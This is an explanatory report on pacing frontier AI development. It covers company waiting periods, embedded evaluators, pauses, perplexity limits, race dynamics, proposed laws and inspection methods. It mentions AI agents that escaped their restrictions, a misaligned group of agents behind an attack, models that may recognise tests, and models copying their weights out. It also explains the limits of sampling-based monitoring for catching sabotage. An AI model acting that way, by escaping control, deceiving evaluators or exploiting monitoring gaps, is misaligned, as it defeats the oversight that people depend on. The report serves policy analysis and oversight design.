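After the Hugging Face attack, the leading AI companies began to change how they train, test and release models. Dario Amodei gave the fullest argument for such changes on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that he changed his mind about the speed of AI development for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it, and the attack had shown how far a misaligned group of agents would go. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could hijack computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

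Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous agents was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks an extra year or two of work with today's models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes starting with embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which is the only step a company can take alone, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

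His second essay, on 30 November, added several measures that Anthropic had adopted by itself. OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours later.

### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Safety research is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time and that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry.

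The aim is to give people time to study a model before it shapes its successor, in case it has an undetected fault. Two weeks is not long for such a study. OpenAI needed nine days just to connect the July attack with its own agents, and METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks.

How much a waiting period slows development depends on how often new models arrive and what the company does in the meantime. If all work on the next model stopped, the time between models would grow by the full waiting period. In practice, researchers can keep working with older models. Suppose research goes 25% faster with each new model than with the one before, just enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems. Without a wait, new models would then arrive at a steady rate.

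| New model without a wait | Waiting period | Interval if research stops | Interval if research continues with older models | Time lost per year if research continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 60 days | 14 days | 74 days | 63 days | 16 days |
| Every 60 days | 90 days | 150 days | 78 days | 82 days |
| Every 14 days | 14 days | 28 days | 17 days | 61 days |
| Every 14 days | 90 days | 104 days | 28 days | 185 days |

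In the first row, the company works at 80% of full speed for 14 days, so it loses 2.8 days per model. If each model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 7 days per model.

The same rule slows a company much more when models arrive quickly. If research continues in the meantime, a 14-day wait makes a two-month cycle 5% longer but a two-week cycle 20% longer. Freedom Bunker (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which fits this effect. The time lost may also explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself but wants at least 60 for everyone. A company can bear the 16 days a year lost to a 14-day wait, but the 82 lost to a 60-day wait would use up most of a three-month lead.

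The exemption for safety work leaves a gap, because a tool that finds faults in training runs makes models safer but also saves time for the people trying to make them more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work, and that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone will check the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model. An evaluator with access to the company's computer logs could do both.

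### Decisions that need a person's approval

Once the wait is over, people still need a way to direct the research. It makes more sense for them to approve the decisions that are hardest to undo, such as starting a large training run, changing what training rewards, or giving agents new permissions, than to approve everything the AI proposes. Approving everything would guard against a series of small, unexamined choices taking the research somewhere nobody intended, but staff who get 12 times as many results can't examine each one closely.

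People could check a random sample of the rest. Suppose agents propose 1,000 experiments a week and the staff have time to review 100 properly. They review the 20 with the most serious consequences and a random 80 of the other 980. If one of those 980 is harmful, it has an 8% chance of being in the sample. If 20 are harmful, the staff have about an 82% chance of seeing at least one. Sampling is therefore much better at revealing repeated harmful behavior than at catching a single act of sabotage. It also takes up senior researchers' time, which is already scarce.

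Before Anthropic begins a more powerful training run, it carries out a risk assessment, which its Responsible Scaling Officer must approve.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear plants need one before they can operate. For an AI model, the argument might be that the model is too weak to do serious harm, that monitoring would catch any attempt, or that the model is well enough aligned not to try. The claim that a model is too weak will fail as models improve, and the claim that it is aligned depends partly on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

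A company could also require a valid safety case before a training run continues past set points. This would address dangers that arise inside the company, long before release. Pausing a 90-day run for three days at each of four points would add 12 days, though the chips could do other work during the pauses.

OpenAI now supports industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want safeguards in place before each step up in capability. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen if a company ignored it.

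It matters who judges a company's safety documents, because the company can write them just to pass a review. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's regulators and another that it actually uses.

### Evaluators inside the company

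Embedded evaluators are meant to keep a company from being the only source of information about its own safety. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). The two versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed on how close the company was to its own threshold, which shows that such choices matter.

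Amodei models his proposal on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would report incidents and examine both how a company trains its models and the finished products. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

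*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made this commitment in September. *'We must slow the pace'* (Financial Express, 2026) quotes Altman promising the same day that "we will do the same". In practice, evaluators have had less access than promised, and METR's access at Anthropic has been incomplete. Mowshowitz thinks evaluators are not getting the full access that employees have because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

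Embedded evaluators take up a company's staff time and increase the risk of leaks. Because the arrangement is voluntary, they can warn people about a dangerous training run but cannot stop it. There also need to be enough of them. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, at a company that has recruited thousands.

### Security for model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the original company's filters, monitoring or waiting period. Good security therefore protects all the other measures, and it also makes it harder for a model to copy itself to computers outside the company.

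Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how many were serious, but it suggests that a company already training some of the world's strongest models had a lot to fix. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and is gradually replacing other companies' software components with its own.

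The largest demand is probably on staff. Dozens of engineers who used to work on capabilities have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Isolation also makes a model less convenient for the company's own researchers.

Protecting a model's weights is not enough to keep unauthorised people from using it. In April, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches. A company can cut off an intruder's access to its model, but it can't take back a stolen copy of the weights.

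### Pauses and what they stopped

Companies have used the word "pause" for several different things.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What stopped | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks, and its largest planned run | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Unclear |
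| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | Continuing, and may last longer |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Continuing until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI paused both times after its agents escaped their restrictions. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety in August. OpenAI's September account, *Path to Astra*, gives the date of the restart.

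The September pause was broader. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 1 December, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* said it was still unclear whether the pause had ended. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and almost certainly tested the model with tools first. So at least part of the pause had probably ended by then, unless the tests took place before it began.

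Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay. The company wanted better security for the new model's weights and better alignment than it had in November. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is much less substantial when compared with the speed-up. If Anthropic improves its models at twice the old pace and stops completely for six weeks in a year, its average pace is still 1.77 times the old one. It would have to stop for half the year to return to the old pace. Smaller research projects have also continued, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for some of the delay.

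Nobody outside Anthropic can check the original schedule. Tech Trenches points out that the company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model "for more than a month" to guard against theft, so the November essay presented an old decision as new. But the earlier disclosure makes the delay more credible, since a company can face legal action over a false statement in a prospectus.

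Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it does little to slow the feedback loop because Anthropic can keep using the model for research. Delaying full internal use, as Anthropic has done with one frontier model, does more to limit the loop. Holding back a release may also widen the gap between what a company has and what outsiders can study. Freedom Bunker reports claims from people familiar with the matter that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more capable than anything they have released.

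### Perplexity as a measure of pace

Companies can't agree on a pace without a way to measure it. In November, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz notes that the company published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and asked other developers to do the same.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appears in a test passage, *p*₂ the probability for the second, and so on for *n* tokens, then

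perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Pretraining lowers perplexity directly, so developers can measure it while a model is still training. They can also predict it fairly well before training starts, because a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows. A limit could therefore apply before a dangerous model exists. If companies set the first threshold at a perplexity of 4 on an agreed text, a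 company would have to show that people can still monitor its models before training one that scored lower. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes. One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has 5.9, although neither predicts the passage better. Measuring perplexity per character instead of per token would solve this. OpenAI also calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Embedded evaluators could test every company's models on the same secret text.

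The other, more serious flaw Pachocki admits is that perplexity doesn't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, which have driven much of the progress since 2024. A company could keep its pretraining perplexity constant and still make its models far more capable with reinforcement learning. Amodei has welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, which is reasonable if companies use it to pace pretraining and use other tests for gains from other methods. No perplexity value corresponds to a human level of ability either, so people would still have to decide how far beyond their own abilities models should be allowed to go.

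### The cost of acting alone

All these measures slow a company down, and its rivals may not adopt them. Anthropic dropped one commitment for this reason on 24 February 2026. The early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

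Anthropic says it made the change in response to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on every developer and the old policy ignored what the others did. In a passage quoted by Futurism, the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive says it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

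The argument has some force, but it can justify almost any retreat, because there will nearly always be a less careful competitor. Anthropic's later delay also shows that it could still slow down a little. However, Anthropic chose to delay instead of being bound by a promise to do so. With a promise to pause, rivals and governments would know roughly when the company will stop. They can't plan around a pause that begins and ends when the company thinks best.

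Anthropic's and OpenAI's restraint did not stop Google, a major competitor, from continuing, which is what careful companies fear. Google was among those that supported Amodei's call in September, yet it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". The releases don't show that Google neglected safety.

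In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that good safety practices spread between companies. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies often become more interested in it afterward. He admits that this "race to the top" works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, made the same day as Anthropic's, supports his argument, although the promise was fairly easy to match.

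A company can probably adopt embedded evaluators, better security and a 14-day wait whatever its rivals do. Anthropic says it gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos earlier in the year, so longer delays are possible, but few companies will keep choosing them. OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A 90-day wait or a limit on capability needs a law or an agreement that companies can verify.

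### Would the companies hand over control anyway?

Slower AI progress postpones the question of what people would still decide once AI systems did everything better. Critics who accuse Anthropic of "Handoverism" think its plan ends with AI in charge. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), Altman told *The New York Times* on 18 November that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea" and that this could happen by accident or by design.

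Amodei rejects the accusation. NDTV Profit reports that he has called claims about AI and "human free will" "absurd". In his November essay, he describes full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, as "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He says he wants a speed limit to keep people involved in AI development.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argues that careful training and the right safeguards can make the risks of AI very small, and he considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong.

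In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it went too far beyond their understanding, and say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it. This position is stronger in principle, because people can take back a delegated decision only if they understand enough to notice that it is going badly. But OpenAI has not said what the limit would be, and it has the same commercial reasons as Anthropic to keep raising it.

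To answer the charge of Handoverism, a company could cap the share of its research that AI may lead. Anthropic estimates that Claude was already leading 26% of the company's research in August. The 14-day rule doesn't limit that share, because a new model can start helping to build its successor on the fifteenth day.

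## What governments can do

A company acting alone can't secure a longer delay than its rivals will accept, but a government can impose one on every company in its territory. A government can also give companies and other countries better reason to believe that their rivals are slowing down too.

### The race problem

Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes how, whenever one AI company holds back for a week, its rivals can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. All the companies may think a slowdown would be safer, but none wants to go first. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

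Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell shows how good the outcome is for A, and the second how good it is for B.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if both slow down. But if A expects B to race, A gets 2 by racing too and nothing by slowing down. Suppose A thinks the chance that B slows down is *p*. Then A gets 4*p* on average by slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, by racing. A should slow down only if *p* is above two thirds. Two developers who both want a slowdown will therefore race if each thinks the other has a 60% chance of slowing down.

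The problem is harder if winning the race alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other developer does, so trust no longer helps. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law can still make slowing down the better choice in every case if racing brings an average penalty of more than 2 points. If the government catches only half the violations, each penalty has to exceed 4 points.

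Public measures change different numbers in the table. Inspections raise *p* and make penalties more likely. Antitrust exemptions let companies agree on common limits without breaking competition law. Amodei suggested limited exemptions of this kind in September, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* Export controls on chips can lengthen a country's lead, so it loses less by slowing down alone. If A would get 1 instead of 0 when it slows down and B races, A needs only a 50% chance that B will slow down, instead of 67%, to justify slowing down itself.

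### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a law for companies whose models are at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
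2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models and audit the companies. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, training or internal use through a clear procedure.
3. Companies admit independent evaluators with nearly the same access as employees.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
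5. The authorities can block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safety and security.

The mandatory wait would change the race between companies the most. A company that waits 90 days alone may lose its lead, but it could keep that lead if all its competitors waited too.

The law's definition of "significantly more capable" matters a lot. Suppose the wait applies only to models that beat every other company's. A company with a 60-day lead finishes a model and must wait 90 days before using it for research. Sixty days after the leader finishes, a rival completes an equally good model. Because that model doesn't advance the frontier, the rival can use it for research at once, 30 days before the leader can use its own. Comparing each model with the same company's earlier ones would avoid penalizing the leader for being first.

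Companies could also avoid the wait by improving in small steps. If the law set the threshold at five points on a capabilities index, a company could train four models, each four points better than the last, and gain 16 points without waiting. To prevent this, the law would have to measure the gain from the last model that had completed a waiting period.

Critics who want a stronger law think even 90 days is too short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, says that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's voluntary 14 days. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would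 follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and six of 90 days to about a year and a half. The longer wait would give people a useful amount of time, but only if they used it to find and fix problems. The agency's power to extend the wait matters more than its initial length, because nobody knows how long a proper study of a much more capable model will take.

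### Who checks the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. A government could use that power to favour a friendly company or punish a critical one.

Amodei had partly addressed this in June. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports that he would limit the power to block models to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wanted guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Courts and published reasons could provide some of that protection, though a court case might take longer than the 90-day wait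 in dispute.

Officials could intervene in AI development even without a new law. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make American companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time". LawAI, a legal research group, warns against relying on existing powers that weren't designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. A narrow law might therefore protect companies from arbitrary decisions better than no new law would.

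Officials might also lack the knowledge to set good rules. Dean Ball wrote in early 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, that the public was relying mostly on faith in the companies, but he opposed binding standards because he doubted that policymakers could design them. He has since come to support laws that keep people in practical control. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, which covered in detail how federal law would override state law but gave far less detail on how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing.

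Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators could judge models case by case, since scientists don't know how to determine what a model might do in future. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. This is a strong objection to the second and fifth principles, which depend on such judgments, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which applies whether or not anyone has found a fault.

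### Incumbents and China

Le Pogam also complains that the largest companies can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules for everyone else. Amodei's outline exempts companies well behind the frontier, so a small start-up would have no obligations. A challenger would face the full cost only as it caught up, when its models would become as dangerous as the leaders'. This timing makes the rule defensible, provided the government pays for the testing or keeps its price low.

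Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for what it proposes. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now promises to make the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests a fair test, which is to write the bill that the essay describes and ask Anthropic whether it supports it.

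An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Trump has said the dangers Amodei described "won't happen" and stressed the need to stay ahead of China, according to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*. Amodei replies that the United States has time for some delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

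If a new model arrives every 60 days and each has a 90-day waiting period, a company that keeps working with older models during the wait loses about 82 days a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would last a little over two years, assuming the gap would otherwise stay the same. If models arrived every two weeks, the company would lose 185 days a year and the lead would last only about one year. The United States could therefore maintain a waiting period without China at first, but doing so would become harder as research accelerates.

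Amodei would try to preserve the lead over China in the meantime. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres. He also wants companies to guard their algorithmic secrets and limit distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. Such controls make it safer to slow down alone, but they may also make China less willing to negotiate.

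### Bills in Congress

When Amodei published his essay, Congress had several frontier AI bills before it but had not passed a comprehensive law. The bills differ most in what they would let companies keep doing.

The FRONTIER Act, one of the bipartisan proposals that Fortune (2026) mentions, relies on private inspectors. As the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes it, the bill covers developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. Each must hire a licensed outside verifier and give the verifier access to its operations and records. The verifier reports to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company can't suppress a bad assessment. But the company chooses its own verifier and might prefer a lenient one. The reports also come every six months, which is slow for an industry where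 one company, Anthropic, finished training three models between July and October 2026.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan negotiated, combines frontier safety rules with preemption, meaning limits on state AI laws. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. ARI, an advocacy group, would accept exclusive federal rules for cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but only once Congress has enacted and implemented a strong law. The order matters because preemption takes effect at once, while an agency may need years to hire experts and write standards.

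Amodei also rejects a common bargain in which companies that follow the rules get protection from lawsuits. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a version of this. Developers could have sought voluntary certification from state-approved private bodies, which would have helped them defend themselves against injury claims.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. That improves the chances of a strong bill, but Trump could still veto it.

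### A letter about the option to slow down

In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have asked the US government to support work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the letter.

The letter asks for the means to slow down, so someone who opposes a slowdown today could still sign it. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three claims behind the letter: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously risky, and an option to slow down is a good response. Fist and Khan are unsure about these claims but want the government to begin with measures that would do little harm if the risks proved exaggerated.

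Developing inspection methods before they are needed is a sensible response to uncertainty, because they take too long to develop during a crisis. This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's view that the United States could act now, because a government can order its own companies to stop without new technology but can't easily confirm that another country's companies have stopped.

Christiano and Wiblin make a more urgent case. In his Toronto lectures, Christiano argued for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, but he would probably slow AI development before all of these are in place.

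### A treaty to halt development

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt. Because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, including the people who built it, they see no benefit in getting there first or more carefully. If both developers in the payoff table believed this, neither would expect to gain from racing, even alone, so neither would have a reason to cheat on a treaty. On this view, the main obstacle to a treaty is that governments don't yet share the belief.

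*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes putting all large collections of AI chips under international monitoring. They suggest a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and owning more than that without monitoring would be illegal. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI methods, and they think countries must be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by force if all else fails.

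The limit is low because algorithms keep getting more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, then after two years a training run can match one that used nine times as much compute. A treaty that restricted only chips would have to keep lowering its limit. Restricting research would avoid that, but governments would have to police ideas and would block useful work. A treaty this strict makes sense only if the danger is about as great as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. A less strict agreement could use some of the same inspection methods, and could come into force while governments still disagreed about the danger.

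### How inspectors could check a slowdown

Amodei says that any agreement with an authoritarian government has to deal with the risk of secret violations. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2024, can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 100,000 chips can complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in 29 days, while eight chips would need about a thousand years.

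A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments could start at the factories by recording each new chip's serial number and owner. Inspectors could then visit random sites to see whether the chips are still there. If an owner has moved 1% of its chips to a secret site, a random check of 300 chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Smuggled chips and chips sold before the register began would be harder to trace.

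Data centres are also hard to hide. A site with 100,000 such chips draws about 140 megawatts including cooling, as much as a large town. Satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines, and electricity companies know how much power each customer uses. The pattern of power use is also a clue to whether a site is training a model, since a training run keeps its chips busy day and night for weeks, while demand from people using a model rises and falls.

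To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors need reports from the developer and a way to check them. A company could declare each large training run in advance, and inspectors could compare its declarations with its machines' records. Suppose a site runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and the company can account for only 8.5 million. The missing half million is less than 6% of the total, but it is enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁵ calculations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. To detect a hidden run of that size, the declarations would have to match the records to within a few percent or better.

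Yonadav Shavit proposed a stricter check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would give inspectors a record of the whole run. Inspectors would then repeat small parts of the training to check that the recorded run produces those snapshots. The process would need to protect the developer's secrets, and nobody has shown that it works between rival countries at the scale of a frontier company.

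### Why automated research is harder to check

Breaking a limit on research automation would leave no comparable physical sign. Agents that improve AI run on the same chips as agents that serve customers, and their work is split into millions of small tasks. OpenAI could secretly move 1% of its tokens to research with hardly any change in its electricity use, and by Chan and colleagues' estimates it would gain 200,000 researcher-days of work every day.

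Inspectors who could read every request would still have to judge what each one was for. An agent that repairs a data-processing program might be working for a customer, for a safety team or on the next frontier model. A company could also use a restricted model to write training examples for an older, permitted one, then use the older model for research.

A waiting period is one of the easier limits to check because it requires little judgment. For 60 or 90 days, only a listed group of safety researchers may use the new model for AI research, so evaluators can search the access records for violations. After the wait ends, evaluators would have to decide how much AI help is too much. A cap on the share of research that AI leads would be even harder to enforce, since Anthropic had to use its own models to estimate that share.

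These checks require people inside the company. American evaluators might get that access at American companies, but neither China nor the United States is likely to admit the other's inspectors soon. A first agreement between the two countries would be easier to verify if it limited large training runs and the chips available for experiments. The limit on chips would indirectly slow automated research, to the extent that such research depends on experiments.

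### What the rules already require

The existing arrangements mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents.

| Arrangement | What it asks of the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |
| US–China dialogue | Nothing directly | None |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and summarise catastrophic risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
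| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Trump and six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September. He called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no one can enforce it in court. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Amodei has welcomed the accord but argues that even one company breaking its voluntary commitments can put the public at risk.

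The dialogue with China began at Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping. Axios reported that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and planned another exchange by November. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. It doesn't limit what either country builds, and neither side has agreed to inspections.

The American state laws bind companies, but the fines are small. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. The laws can still matter, because a company that lies in a required report risks lawsuits and a scandal as well as a fine. Mondaq reported in April that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

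The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models itself, and order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue, which is far less than losing its European customers would cost.

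The EU's rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the market. They largely exempt a model that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or affect people's rights. A developer could therefore keep its best model in-house, use it to build the next one and remain mostly outside the Commission's authority. California's law covers part of this gap by requiring reports on the risks of internal use, but it doesn't let the state stop that use. None of the five arrangements requires a company to wait before using a new model to build its successor.
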